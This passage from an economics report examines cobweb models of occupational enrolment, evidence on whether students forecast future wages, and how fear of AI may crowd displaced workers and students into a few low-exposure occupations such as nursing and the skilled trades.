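Enrolment and pay in an occupation can rise and fall for two reasons. In a cobweb, each glut causes the next shortage. Alternatively, something outside the market, such as a change in the oil price or a government programme, raises demand, and the workforce takes years to catch up. When demand falls back, the workforce takes years to shrink. Both produce a shortage followed by a glut, but only a cobweb would continue without another outside change.

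Economists have often accepted the cobweb model on too little evidence. Larson complained that they treated any link between output and past prices as proof of the whole mechanism. He did accept one case, American onions, where Suits and Koizumi had found that prices and harvests alternated year by year almost as the textbook describes. The evidence from pigs was more doubtful. When Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler examined the British pig cycle in 1935, they found that breeders reacted to profits at once, without the lag that the theory needs, and that changes in demand and foreign supply were probably extremely important.

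One way to tell the two apart is to check whether high and low prices alternate, as they do in a simple cobweb. Gouel reports that in actual farm prices one high year tends to follow another, and he counts this against most cobweb models. The test doesn't transfer directly to occupations. In the first table above, the wage rarely changes direction from one year to the next, even though every movement after the initial shock comes from within the market. For an occupation, it is more useful to compare the wage when people chose it with the wage when they qualified.

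That comparison shows whether people keep making the same mistake. In the worked path with *e* at 6, eight consecutive classes, those starting in years 0 to 7, earn less on qualifying than the wage they saw when they chose. The next six earn more. Such regular mistakes are typical of a cobweb, and students could in principle notice and correct them. Outside shocks would surprise people in no particular pattern. The economist Nicholas Buchanan objected in 1939 that producers caught in an undamped cobweb would lose more money than they made and eventually go out of business. This is a serious problem for a theory of farmers, who plant every year, but less serious for one of students, most of whom choose once and never get to apply the lesson.

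Gouel also draws evidence from market size. Bad harvests in different places partly cancel out when traders can move grain between them, so outside shocks should matter less in larger markets, while cycles caused by forecasting errors would not be expected to shrink. Grain prices in early modern Europe became steadier as trade costs fell, and prices have been more volatile when wars or trade barriers isolated countries. He concludes that outside shocks drive a significant part of farm price movements, though he calls his overall conclusion tentative. The evidence comes from goods that traders can store and ship, so it applies to occupations only by analogy.

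Price and quantity records alone may never be enough to tell whether a market follows a cobweb. Zvi Eckstein showed in the 1980s that well-informed producers who find it costly to adjust can generate the same data as a simple cobweb. The same problem arises with enrolment. QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, a worked example from an open teaching project, models the workforce as in the equation above, with four years of training and 5% exits, but its students forecast their future pay. After a one-off rise in demand that gradually fades, enrolment jumps and then, if pay is sensitive enough to the number of workers, falls below normal, even though nobody has made a foreseeable mistake. A dip in enrolment after a boom is therefore weak evidence of a cobweb.

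A better test is to look for the cause of each upswing and check what happened when there was no new shock. American petroleum engineering expanded in the 1970s, stayed stable for three decades, and boomed again when oil prices rose sharply in the 2000s, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*. A self-generating cycle with a four-year lag would have had time for two full swings during the quiet decades. Since the second boom also had an obvious outside cause, a sequence of shocks explains the record better. But William Brock and Cars Hommes (1997) built a model in which people pay for good forecasts only after costly mistakes and go back to guessing from the last price when the market is calm. The model produces long quiet spells broken by booms and busts, so a stable period doesn't rule out a self-generating cycle.

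Most real episodes probably combine an outside shock with some overshoot. Fear of AI would be an outside shock, because it can raise the number of people who choose an occupation at any given wage. Suppose that it permanently adds 50% to the classes entering a four-year occupation with an *e* of 3 and a *b* of 1. The workforce would peak at about 13.6% above its old level and settle at 12.5% above it (50% divided by 1 + *e* × *b*), with pay 12.5% lower. That loss would last as long as the fear did, and hardly any of it would come from a cycle. If people then stopped worrying about AI, the next class to enrol would be 37.5% smaller than normal, because students would be responding only to the low wage.

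## Do students look ahead? Tests on engineers, teachers and scientists

Cobweb swings happen when students expect today's wage to still hold when they qualify. If they took account of the large classes ahead of them, fewer would enrol late in a shortage, and the later glut would be much smaller. Since the 1970s economists have studied whether students look ahead, mostly in engineering, teaching and science, where records of enrolment and pay go back decades.

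### Three ways to forecast a wage

Suppose nurses' pay jumps 20% relative to other jobs, and a student has to guess what it will be when she qualifies in four years. If she has myopic expectations, she assumes the 20% premium will remain.

With *adaptive expectations*, she moves her old forecast only part of the way towards the latest wage. If she moves it halfway, she expects a 10% premium. A student who chooses a year later, with pay still 20% up, expects 15%. These forecasts are steadier than myopic ones, but they are still based only on past wages.

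With *rational expectations*, she uses all the information available when she chooses, including why pay rose and how many people are already in training. If hospitals have expanded permanently, she expects a premium of less than 20%, because the classes ahead of her will have brought it down by the time she qualifies. She can still be wrong, as John Muth required only that people's mistakes follow no pattern they could have spotted and corrected. Few eighteen-year-olds make such calculations, but the theory requires only that the average student behave roughly as if she did.

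### Freeman's engineers

The best-known case for myopic students is Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, which covers the United States from 1948 to 1972. First-year engineering enrolment fell to about 30,000 in 1950, reached nearly 79,000 in 1957, and was back down to 52,000 in 1972 after another dip and recovery. Freeman explained these movements with two equations:

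freshmen = *a*₁ × engineers' starting salary − *a*₂ × other professionals' pay + *a*₃ × last year's freshmen

starting salary = *c*₁ × research spending + *c*₂ × output of durable goods − *c*₀ × number of new graduates

In the freshman equation, students look at what engineers earn now and what they could earn elsewhere. In the salary equation, employers pay more when research and manufacturing are growing and less when many engineers graduate. Together, the two equations form a cobweb model, because a large graduating class lowers the salary the next freshmen see.

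In the master's thesis *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, Syverson (1988) rebuilt the data and re-estimated Freeman's equations. An earlier version of Freeman's model, for 1948 to 1967, fit less well than Freeman had reported, and few of its coefficients were statistically significant, probably because records from the late 1940s were poor. The 1976 version reproduced almost exactly. Research spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation in starting salaries.

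Syverson then extended the data to 1986. In the resulting equation, a 1% rise in research spending is associated with 0.35% more freshmen in the same year. A 1% rise in the pay of other young graduates is associated with 1.21% fewer freshmen, and a 1% larger previous graduating class with 0.26% fewer. Measures of the number of young people added almost nothing to the equation, although many colleges at the time feared that a shrinking teenage population would cut enrolment.

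The table compares actual first-year enrolment with the equation's predictions. Syverson estimated the equation without data from 1985 and 1986, so the predictions for those two years are a real test, though a short one.

| Year | Actual freshmen | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 78,757 | 79,566 | +1% |
| 1962 | 64,707 | 65,664 | +1% |
| 1970 | 71,661 | 61,096 | −15% |
| 1973 | 51,925 | 59,251 | +14% |
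| 1982 | 115,303 | 106,976 | −7% |
| 1984 | 105,249 | 109,764 | +4% |
| 1985 | 103,225 | 103,059 | 0% |
| 1986 | 99,238 | 96,067 | −3% |

The predictions are close in most years but least accurate around turning points, which matter most to someone choosing a career. Predicted enrolment peaked in 1984, two years after actual enrolment. The equation also includes enrolment in the previous two years, which would help almost any equation follow a series that changes gradually.

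Syverson's estimates do produce a cycle. If a fixed share of each class graduates four or five years after enrolling, a disturbance sets off swings that last roughly nine to 11 years, each less than half the size of the one before. Enrolment also swings in Syverson's baseline forecast, rising from about 93,000 in 1987 to 114,000 in 1992 and falling to under 100,000 in 1997, even though research spending, manufacturing and other salaries all grow steadily. The swings fade, as the previous section's thresholds would suggest for responses of ordinary strength.

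None of this proves that students are myopic, because a student who looks ahead would also avoid engineering after a very large class had graduated, knowing that those graduates would compete with her for years. Syverson noticed that Peter Pashigian, who assumed rational expectations in a 1977 study of American lawyers, arrived at a very similar equation for the number of new students. Freeman's *Legal "Cobwebs"* (1975) had applied a cobweb model to the legal profession, but Pashigian concluded that the cobweb did not describe it because the supply of lawyers adjusted too slowly. Mark Berger found in 1988 that students choosing a degree subject responded to predicted earnings over a whole career rather than to starting salaries, which counts against Freeman's assumption.

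Freeman's approach also treats engineering graduates as the supply of engineers. In 2013 only 38% of people with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers, and between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers had degrees in other subjects, according to *The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018). Because workers can move into and out of engineering, the workforce can adjust without waiting for new students, so a swing in enrolment need not cause an equally large swing in the number of engineers.

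### Ryoo and Rosen's model

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built a model in which students judge a career by trying to forecast its pay over their whole working lives. The model has four equations, given here in the simplified form that QuantEcon uses for teaching.

**Demand.** *w*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) − *a* · *N*(*t*)

The wage *w* falls as the number of engineers *N* grows. *D* stands for everything else that affects what employers will pay, such as research spending.

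**The stock.** *N*(*t* + *k*) = (1 − *d*) · *N*(*t* + *k* − 1) + *n*(*t*)

The workforce in *k* years will be the workers who remain from the year before plus *n*, the class that enrols today. As before, *d* is the exit rate.

**The value of entering.** *v*(*t*) = β^*k* × the expected total of *w*(*t* + *k*) + β(1 − *d*) · *w*(*t* + *k* + 1) + β²(1 − *d*)² · *w*(*t* + *k* + 2) + …

A student adds up the wages she expects from the year she qualifies. She gives later years less weight because she may have left the occupation by then and because she would rather have money sooner. The discount factor β measures this preference for money sooner. With an interest rate of 5%, β is about 0.95, so a dollar next year is worth about 95 cents today.

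**Entry.** *n*(*t*) = *s* · *v*(*t*) + *S*(*t*)

More students enrol when the career is worth more, and *s* measures how strongly they respond. *S* covers other influences, such as prospects in competing professions.

The demand and stock equations work much as they do in the cobweb model, but here the value of entering depends on future wages and therefore on how many people are now in training. When engineering schools are full, a student who looks ahead expects to graduate into a crowded occupation and is less likely to enrol, even if today's pay is excellent. A myopic student would ignore the full classes until those students had graduated and pay had fallen.

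### Why a longer lag makes careful students more cautious

Suppose a burst of demand raises engineers' pay by $10,000 this year, and a fraction ρ of the previous year's premium remains in each later year. If we ignore for now the effect of extra graduates on pay, a student who enrols today will earn a premium of ρ^*k* × $10,000 when she qualifies *k* years later. Because she has to wait for it, that premium is worth (βρ)^*k* × $10,000 to her now.

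For a four-year degree and a β of about 0.95, QuantEcon calculates this factor as 0.67 if ρ is 0.95, and 0.0013 if ρ is 0.2. The premium in her first working year is therefore worth about $6,700 to her today if ρ is 0.95, and $13 if ρ is 0.2. Counting all later years too, with a 5% chance of leaving the occupation each year, the premium is worth about $47,700 with the higher ρ and $16 with the lower. A myopic student would see the same $10,000 in both cases and be equally keen to enrol.

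The next table shows how the factor changes with the training lag, using the same interest rate of 5%.

| Training lag | Permanent shift (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.036 |
| 4 years | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.051 | 0.0013 |
| 6 years | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.00005 |
| 10 years | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.066 | 0.0006 | almost 0 |

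Longer training therefore makes a glut more likely in the cobweb model, but it discourages students who look ahead, because they expect to miss more of a temporary premium while they train. In QuantEcon's simulations, where ρ is 0.8, enrolment rises less after a jump in demand when training takes seven years rather than four, and less still when it takes ten.

When demand has shifted permanently, the lag matters much less. Even with ten years of training, the factor is 0.61, and the remaining discount reflects only the wait. A careful student therefore has to judge how long a shortage will last, which is harder than finding out how large it is.

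### What Ryoo and Rosen found

Ryoo and Rosen tested their model on about 40 years of American data on pay, engineering degrees and research spending. To separate changes in engineering from overall economic growth, they compared engineering graduates with all college graduates and research spending with national income. They found that enrolment was very sensitive to career prospects. According to *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), the National Research Council's report of a workshop where they presented the work, demand for engineers responded much less strongly to research spending.

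They also compared models in which students forecast from current wages alone, from past wages, from estimates of future wages, or from past and future wages together. They concluded that students look ahead, so enrolment should swing less than a cobweb model implies. Their published claim is only that a model in which students use some forward-looking elements fits the data reasonably well, so many students may still not look far ahead.

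Other participants at the workshop doubted that foresight would help much when it was most needed, because a change of direction is harder to forecast than a trend and may not show up in statistics until years later. They also pointed out that the model did not treat immigration separately, although it is an important source of engineers. Forecasting is even harder for people with doctorates, since training takes longer and lifetime earnings are harder to predict. Students may also overrate their chances of tenure or a major discovery, and enrol even when they know that typical pay is low.

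### Teachers: similar fit, different futures

School teaching should be a good place to find students who look ahead, because much of the demand for teachers is predictable. A child born this year will need a first-grade teacher in about six years, which is longer than it usually takes to train one. In *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* (1983), Gary Zarkin compared the two theories using the market for American public school teachers. The cobweb model fitted the data almost as well as the rational expectations model, even though large changes in demand could have been forecast. But the two models behaved very differently in Zarkin's simulations.

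A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. It uses the occupation from the previous section, in which employers suddenly want 100,000 workers instead of 80,000, training takes four years, 5% of workers leave each year, *e* is 6 and *b* is 1. The middle column below repeats the path for myopic students. In the right-hand column, each class responds just as strongly, but to the actual wage in the year it qualifies.

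| Year | Workforce if students expect today's wage (thousands) | Workforce if students foresee the wage (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 89.3 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| 9 | 111.0 | 97.0 |
| 13 | 101.3 | 99.1 |
| 17 | 94.4 | 99.8 |

With foresight, the shortage shrinks by 27% a year once the first new class arrives. Each year's gap is (1 − *d*) / (1 + *d* × *e* × *b*) of the previous year's. That fraction is positive however strongly students respond, so the shortage never becomes a glut. Students who started in year 0 correctly expect a premium of 14.6% instead of 20%.

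In years 4 and 5, the two workforces differ by only 2% to 5%, so an economist could easily fit either model to imperfect data from the recovery. The difference becomes obvious only later, when the model with myopic students has 11,000 more workers than employers want at the normal wage. Two models that fit past data equally well can therefore disagree on whether a rush into a shelter occupation will end in a surplus.

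### Biomedical doctorates after the budget boom

Economists got another test when the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, doubled from about $13.7 billion in fiscal year 1998 to almost $28.1 billion in 2004. Biomedical scientists' pay rose relative to pay in other jobs, and their numbers grew too. A doctorate in the field often takes six years or more, so students who enrolled near the end of the boom would finish around 2010.

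Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, tested whether enrolment followed current pay and employment, as it would if students were myopic, or conditions when students would finish. They compared biomedical pay with what biology and chemistry graduates earned in other careers, and adjusted for the number of people finishing degrees in those subjects. Enrolment followed conditions at the time of entry. A 1% rise in biomedical scientists' current relative pay was associated with about 3.4% more new students.

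If *b* is between 0.5 and 1, as Freeman's estimates for broader groups suggest, an entry response of 3.4 would cause an overshoot after six years of training, but not growing swings. The timing of what followed looks like a cobweb, since the extra graduates reached the job market just as NIH funding stopped growing. After 2006 the number of new doctorates generally exceeded growth in related jobs, starting pay fell relative to other work, and people spent longer in temporary research posts.

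But funded places seem to have mattered at least as much as pay. Each additional NIH-funded traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship brought in about one more new student that same year. American laboratories rely on graduate students for much of their research, so a larger budget immediately created paid places for students as well as jobs for trained scientists, whether or not the students would find permanent jobs later. A student who accepted a funded place may have been responding to a good offer without forecasting pay six years ahead.

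The study has only 12 years of pay data, from 1999 to 2010, covering one boom and its aftermath. The recession that began in 2007 also makes the glut hard to interpret, since older professors put off retirement and more people went to graduate school to avoid the weak job market. The study is good evidence that enrolment follows current conditions, but weaker evidence that students misjudged the future.

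### Cycles with good forecasts

Enrolment can rise and fall even when students forecast well. Majumdar and Shimmotsu, in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, estimated a version of Ryoo and Rosen's model for Canadian scientists and engineers and used it to trace the effects of higher research spending. In the model, after a permanent increase, the workforce moved fairly smoothly towards its new level, completing 80% of the change within two to eight years, in addition to the four years of training. After a one-off increase, the number of science graduates rose, then fell below its long-run level and stayed there for a long time.

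The students attracted by the temporary increase kept working long after the money was spent, so the occupation needed fewer newcomers until they left. A later student who saw the smaller classes might mistakenly conclude that the occupation was in decline.

Large classes can also cause shortages when they retire. If everyone in an occupation worked for exactly 35 years, a class of twice the usual size would leave twice the usual gap 35 years later, and a sensible response would be to train another large class. Differences in retirement age spread out this effect, but a burst of hiring within a few years can still lead to another decades later. *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* presents a model in which the number of entrants can move in cycles even though workers forecast wages correctly and change occupations freely. Whether it does depends on how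 output varies with the numbers of workers employed.

Good forecasts also fail when something unpredictable happens. A student who enrolled in 2001 might reasonably have expected medical research funding to keep growing for some years, and been wrong. Thousands of students with the same information would have made the same mistake, causing a glut even though none of them was myopic. Rational expectations rule out a long series of similar mistakes, but not one large shared mistake.

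### Forecasting AI without a past to learn from

In these studies, demand for engineers depended on research budgets and manufacturing output, and demand for teachers depended on births. People could learn from many years of records how long a rise in demand usually lasted. No such record exists for AI's effect on occupations, because systems able to do much of an office worker's job are only a few years old. Syverson assumed that the number of engineers needed for a given amount of work changed slowly, and warned that a technological breakthrough would require new estimates.

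It is therefore hard to imagine students having rational expectations in the strict sense. After a bad year for hiring, one well-informed student considering computing might believe that the slump is mostly a correction after the pandemic and that half of it will disappear each year. Another might believe that AI has permanently lowered demand. For a four-year degree, on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation, a $10,000 fall in pay this year would lower the first student's estimate of the value of the whole career by about $940 and the second's by about $86,000. Both are reasoning correctly from their beliefs, and the available data can't yet show which is right.

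Adaptive expectations, by contrast, work best when a disturbance is brief. If pay rises by 20% for a single year, a student who moves her forecast halfway toward current pay expects a 10% premium, and her error is half that of a myopic student. But if AI reduces an occupation's pay by three percentage points every year, a myopic student starting a four-year degree will overestimate her pay at graduation by 12 points. A student who has been revising her forecast halfway each year will overestimate it by 15, because she still gives weight to earlier years, when pay was higher.

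Students' choices since 2022 look more like reactions to visible conditions than foresight. Computing enrolment fell sharply in 2025 and 2026, after young workers in exposed occupations had been struggling to find jobs for some time. That timing fits Freeman's account of students better than Ryoo and Rosen's, though students waiting for clearer evidence about AI would have behaved the same way.

Students probably judge pay and vacancies by what they can see today, and add a belief about AI that they share with many others and cannot test. If that belief is wrong, their mistakes won't cancel out, because they will be in the same direction. A student choosing a shelter occupation can't know what AI will do to the demand for electricians or nurses in 2030, but most of the people who will qualify by then have already enrolled, and she can find out roughly how many there are.

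## Why people leaving exposed work crowd into the same few occupations

People leaving exposed work often crowd into a few of the several hundred occupations open to American workers, for reasons that differ between adults and students. Adults with office skills tend to move to similar jobs, which AI also threatens. Students have more choice, but many of them avoid the same uncertain careers and consult the same rankings of safe ones, which point towards health care and the trades.

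### The easiest moves offer little refuge

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, described 306 American occupations by how much each relies on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, and had ChatGPT judge which of 19,200 work tasks AI could do without a person. Occupations that need similar skills had similar exposure. By Fan's scores, AI could do 86% of an economist's tasks and 71% of an electrical engineer's, and those two jobs need much the same mix of skills. It could do 8% of a licensed practical nurse's tasks and 2% of a textile machine operator's, which both rely more on manual skill.

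Fan estimated how readily people move between occupations by studying an earlier wave of automation. Robots, machinery and ordinary software lowered pay in some occupations between 1980 and 2000, and Fan used census data to measure how employment responded. When relative pay changes by 1%, relative employment changes by about 4.8% between two cognitive occupations, 2.1% between two manual ones, and only 1.1% between occupations that use different kinds of skill. A model that treats all moves as equally easy gives an estimate of 3.1% for every pair, which would greatly overstate how many office workers would become electricians.

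When workers can't easily leave an occupation, a fall in demand lowers their pay instead of moving them elsewhere. Fan estimates that between 20% and 50% of a change in demand passes through to wages, and about 35% in the occupations most exposed to AI. If demand for such an occupation fell by 30%, pay would fall by roughly 10%. Cognitive workers whose pay fell by a third would recover only about 27% of the loss by changing occupation.

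In the occupations least exposed to AI, 40% to 45% of a rise in demand goes into higher wages, because displaced office workers cannot easily move in and compete. Experienced office workers therefore crowd into neighbouring office jobs instead. But students have no office career to give up, so if they see electricians' pay rising and expect it to last, they may rush into the trade.

These figures for AI are projections, and Fan assumes that AI will lower pay by as much, for a given level of exposure, as automation did between 1980 and 2010. The census data combine people who changed occupation with young people who chose a different occupation from the start, so the estimate of 1.1 is probably too high for a 50-year-old clerk and too low for a school-leaver. In Fan's calculations, shifts in employment have absorbed about two-thirds of the change in demand from automation since 1985, but they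 would at first absorb less than a third of the change from AI if it reached the same scale by 2030.

In Germany, too, similar jobs tend to decline together. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, measured similarity by workers' actual moves between jobs from 1975 to 1984, so their result does not depend on anyone's opinion of which jobs are alike. One exception is medical laboratory work. The economists project that it will shrink after 2022 as machines take over its tasks, but its workers can move into patient care, where demand is growing.

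### Where people leaving declining occupations go

In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) studied people who changed occupation. They used an annual US household survey for 2018 to 2024, which asks people whether their job differs from the main one they held the year before. They kept only occupations with high AI exposure and used official ten-year projections to sort them into growing, stable and declining.

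In a year, 10.1% of workers in declining occupations changed occupation, the same share as in stable occupations and slightly more than the 9.5% in growing ones. The groups differed more in where they went. Of the people who left a declining occupation, 38% entered another declining one and about 28% entered a growing one. Only about 18% of people who left a growing occupation entered a declining one.

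The paper's best-known result is that workers leaving declining occupations are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. That figure is a ratio of odds from a statistical model that adjusts for the size of each occupation and the characteristics of each worker. In a plain count, 38% of these workers enter another declining occupation and 28% enter a growing one, a ratio of about 1.4. Workers do tend to get stuck in declining occupations, but much less than the 5.2 figure suggests.

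Moving from one declining occupation to another also usually doesn't lead to better-paid work. Song and colleagues counted a move as upward if median pay was at least 5% higher in the new occupation. For white workers aged 35 to 56 with a high-school education, they estimated that 30% of moves between declining occupations were upward, compared with 43% of moves from a declining occupation to a growing one. The other 70% of moves between declining occupations were sideways or downward. The survey ended in 2024 and the projections reflect every cause of decline, so the study describes the paths that workers displaced by AI are likely to take, but cannot show how many AI has already displaced.

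### Competition in the next-best occupation

Each person who moves into a neighbouring occupation adds to the competition there. *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* (Koca, 2025) gives the example of computer scientists who respond to AI by becoming engineers. This limits their own losses, but engineers then face more competition even if AI can do little of an engineer's work. An exposure score for engineering would not measure this effect.

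Koca modelled how workers move between occupations in response to AI, using records of a random 2% of German workers from 1998 to 2021 and 34 groups of occupations. From wages and job histories, Koca identified four types of worker. Two are generalists, who do about equally well in most fields. The other two are specialists, who make up about 45% of the workforce and do much better in some fields than in others. In the simulation, AI raises the output of workers in exposed occupations, and people then move to wherever they earn most. Average wages rise, but generalists gain relative to specialists, because a specialist who moves loses the advantage that made her well paid.

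Exposed workers also seem to find it unusually hard to leave. Koca estimated the cost of leaving each occupation, including anything that holds people back, such as lost experience. For business management, the cost is slightly more than the average wage. It is about 90% of the average wage for both finance and computing, and 27% for interior construction. The three fields with the highest costs are among the four most exposed.

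The largest movement in the simulation is from manufacturing and construction into business, law and administration, the most exposed group, and there is no rush into shelter occupations. Koca assumes that AI does its tasks for free, so a worker who hands over half of her tasks produces twice as much, and that customers buy enough of the extra output to keep her pay rising. If customers bought only a little more, pay in exposed occupations would fall and people would leave. Whether workers enter or leave exposed occupations therefore depends on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper, which nobody yet knows for most occupations.

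AI could also open some occupations that these workers can't enter now. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that it can reduce the expertise an occupation requires, so more people can enter. A clerk might then do work that used to need a paralegal's training. But other workers could enter the occupation too, and its pay would tend to fall unless AI raised its workers' productivity enough to compensate.

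### Caution steers people the same way

Students have to commit to a field before they know what AI will do to it. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled how they choose among 14 training paths, including manual trades, medicine, engineering and no training at all. A cautious student subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the pay she expects:

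value of a path = expected pay − (ρ / 2) × variance of pay

Pay is measured in logarithms, so differences are roughly percentages, and ρ measures how much the worker dislikes risk. Palazzo sets it at 2. If AI's effect on pay in some field has a standard deviation of 30%, the variance is 0.09, and she treats the field as if it paid about 9% less. In the model, if only one path had this uncertainty and it trained a tenth of the workforce, it would lose about 5% of its workers even though its expected demand had not changed.

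Palazzo measures uncertainty by the gap between the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do and the share that it already does. The wider the gap, the harder it is to predict how much of the work AI will end up doing. Palazzo bases expected demand on the change in official job projections between 2021 and 2024. Architecture is the most uncertain path. Demand for architects is expected to rise, yet the model's architecture workforce shrinks by 4% if students want an average of 10% extra pay for taking the risk, and by 7% if they want 15%. Palazzo chose these premiums rather than estimating them from students' behaviour, so the losses illustrate what caution could do.

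Some students who avoid architecture choose safer paths, such as the manual trades, where they lower each other's pay. With Palazzo's values, if demand for a path with a tenth of the workforce rises by 10%, pay rises by about 8% and newcomers meet the rest of the added demand. Expected pay stays within 6% of its 2022 level in all 14 paths.

That reassuring result depends heavily on how weakly students respond to pay. In the cobweb model, Palazzo's entry response is below 0.8 and the wage response is 0.35, so their product is under 0.3. Freeman's estimates imply a product between 1 and 3, which would mean newcomers absorb between half and three-quarters of the pay gain. The students in Palazzo's model also foresee how many others will choose each path, so they never overshoot, whereas students who judged by today's pay could.

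Recent enrolment only partly fits the model. Students are avoiding computing, as predicted, but engineering enrolment at four-year colleges grew in spring 2026, and engineering is a path that Palazzo's cautious students avoid. Real students may not see the field as uncertain, or they may care more about its pay. The model also leaves out how similar the paths are. It assumes that people who give up on one path spread across all the others in proportion to their size, so a would-be architect is no more likely than a would-be lawyer to choose engineering. Real students probably concentrate more than this.

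### Many readers, one list

A student who wants to avoid AI needs to know which jobs are safe, but the published estimates disagree. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compared seven measures of exposure, including their own. The table shows the two occupations at the top of each ranking for six of these measures.

| How researchers measured exposure | Year | Most exposed occupations | Link with pay |
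|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that people send to Claude and ChatGPT | 2026 | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst | Higher-paid jobs more exposed |
| GPT-4's ratings of tasks a language model could do | 2024 | Telephone operator, telemarketer | Higher-paid jobs more exposed |
| Survey ratings of abilities that AI could supply | 2021 | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner | Higher-paid jobs more exposed |
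| Overlap between AI patents and job descriptions | 2020 | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician | Higher-paid jobs more exposed |
| Survey ratings of activities suited to machine learning | 2018 | Mechanical drafter, mortician | None |
| Obstacles such as dexterity and social skill | 2017 | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter | Lower-paid jobs more exposed |

The seventh measure also uses requests to Claude, and agrees closely with Steele and Cruz's own (a correlation of 0.89). The three oldest measures agree very little with each other or with the newer ones. Someone considering an apprenticeship would get contradictory advice, because the patent measure and the 2017 measure rank hands-on work among the most exposed, while the measures published since 2021 rank it among the least.

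The measures differ partly because they count different things as AI. Inventors patent machines more often than uses of a chatbot, so a measure built on patents rates physical and technical work as more exposed. The 2017 measure predates large language models and resembles earlier forecasts of automation. Newer measures probably better reflect the AI that employers now use, but they still give different ratings for individual jobs.

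Steele and Cruz average five of the measures, leaving out the 2017 one and one that closely duplicates their own. They find that occupations with above-median pay and below-median exposure are mostly in health care and in jobs that need about two years of training, such as the skilled trades. They published the results as an online tool for students and career counsellors. Averaging is sensible for one person choosing an occupation, because errors in the separate measures partly cancel out.

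Ranking occupations by exposure to AI can cause crowding when many people follow the same ranking. Suppose that 100,000 people leave office work in the same year and can enter six occupations, each with 821,000 jobs, as many as the electricians' trade. Suppose also that each 1% increase in an occupation's workers lowers its pay by 1%. If people consult different rankings and spread out evenly, each occupation grows by 2% and pay falls by 2%, or about $1,300 a year at electricians' median pay. If they all choose the top occupation in one ranking, it grows by 12% and pay falls by about $7,700. The single ranking may well measure exposure more accurately, but that doesn't prevent the larger fall in pay.

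Bad measures would be a poor way to spread people out, since some would then train for jobs that AI is about to take. In practice, people would not all choose a single occupation. The health occupations Steele and Cruz favour include doctors, pharmacists, veterinarians, sonographers and several kinds of therapist as well as nurses. But a 30-year-old secretary cannot realistically become a doctor, so she has far fewer options, and other secretaries have nearly the same ones.

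Exposure rankings also don't respond to crowding the way pay does. A surplus of electricians lowers their wages but doesn't change their exposure score, which depends on what AI can do. Steele and Cruz's comparison uses pay figures from 2022, so it would not show later crowding until they were updated. People who choose mainly by exposure may therefore keep entering an occupation long after it has filled up.

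### When schools make the mistake

What schools teach can also lead students into the same occupations. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, models a school that uses AI wherever it improves teaching most. In programming, for example, AI tutors make basic coding easier to learn, so the school spends more time on it, while AI assistants reduce what employers will pay basic coders. The school sees the better test results at once, but the lower pay comes later and doesn't affect its budget. In the model, the mismatch between what students learn and what employers want grows as AI spreads.

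For this to happen, AI must help to teach the same skills that it can replace at work. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, and used a language model to rank the same skills by how easily AI could replace them over the next five to ten years. Across the 90 skills rated by both, the rank correlation was 0.377, which means the two rankings put a random pair of skills in the same order roughly seven times in ten. The educators also expected AI to be less useful for teaching qualities such as perseverance.

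This is a pilot study of only 20 educators, who were not a random sample. Its measure of workplace risk is another prediction by an AI system, and the teachers' judgments and the language model's predictions may reflect the same popular beliefs about what AI does well. The correlation supports Peterson's assumption but cannot show that schools have begun to teach the wrong things.

Peterson distinguishes this error from that of students in a cobweb model, who overlook the other people entering the occupation. Peterson's school overlooks that one technology affects both the classroom and the workplace, so it could know exactly how many students every other school was training and still make its mistake. That mistake crowds students into exposed skills such as routine programming, whereas people who follow exposure rankings crowd into shelter occupations.

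### Three meanings of herding

The word "herding" covers behaviour with quite different causes. If 300 office clerks in one county enrol in the same nursing programme one autumn, they may be copying each other. Each clerk sees colleagues sign up, assumes that they know something she doesn't, and follows, although she would have chosen differently on her own information.

Workers may also choose the same occupation without speaking to one another, because each has read that AI will take over clerical work and that hospitals need nurses. Palazzo's students behave this way, reacting separately to the same facts about AI.

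Or the clerks may have few options. Suppose the county has only two programmes that a person with a job can attend, and nursing leads to better pay. Every clerk would choose nursing again even if she knew the other 299 had chosen it too. This is closest to what Fan and Song and colleagues describe among adults, although the workers they describe mostly get stuck in office jobs rather than reaching nursing.

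The college would record 300 new students in every case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need to know what the clerks knew and what else they could have done. If clerks are copying one another, enrollment should spread from early entrants to people who know them, and clerks in two similar counties could crowd into different occupations because different people moved first. If they are reacting to national news, enrollment should rise in both counties at about the same time, including among people who know nobody in training. If they lack other options, some should switch as soon as another college opens an affordable course, even without new information.

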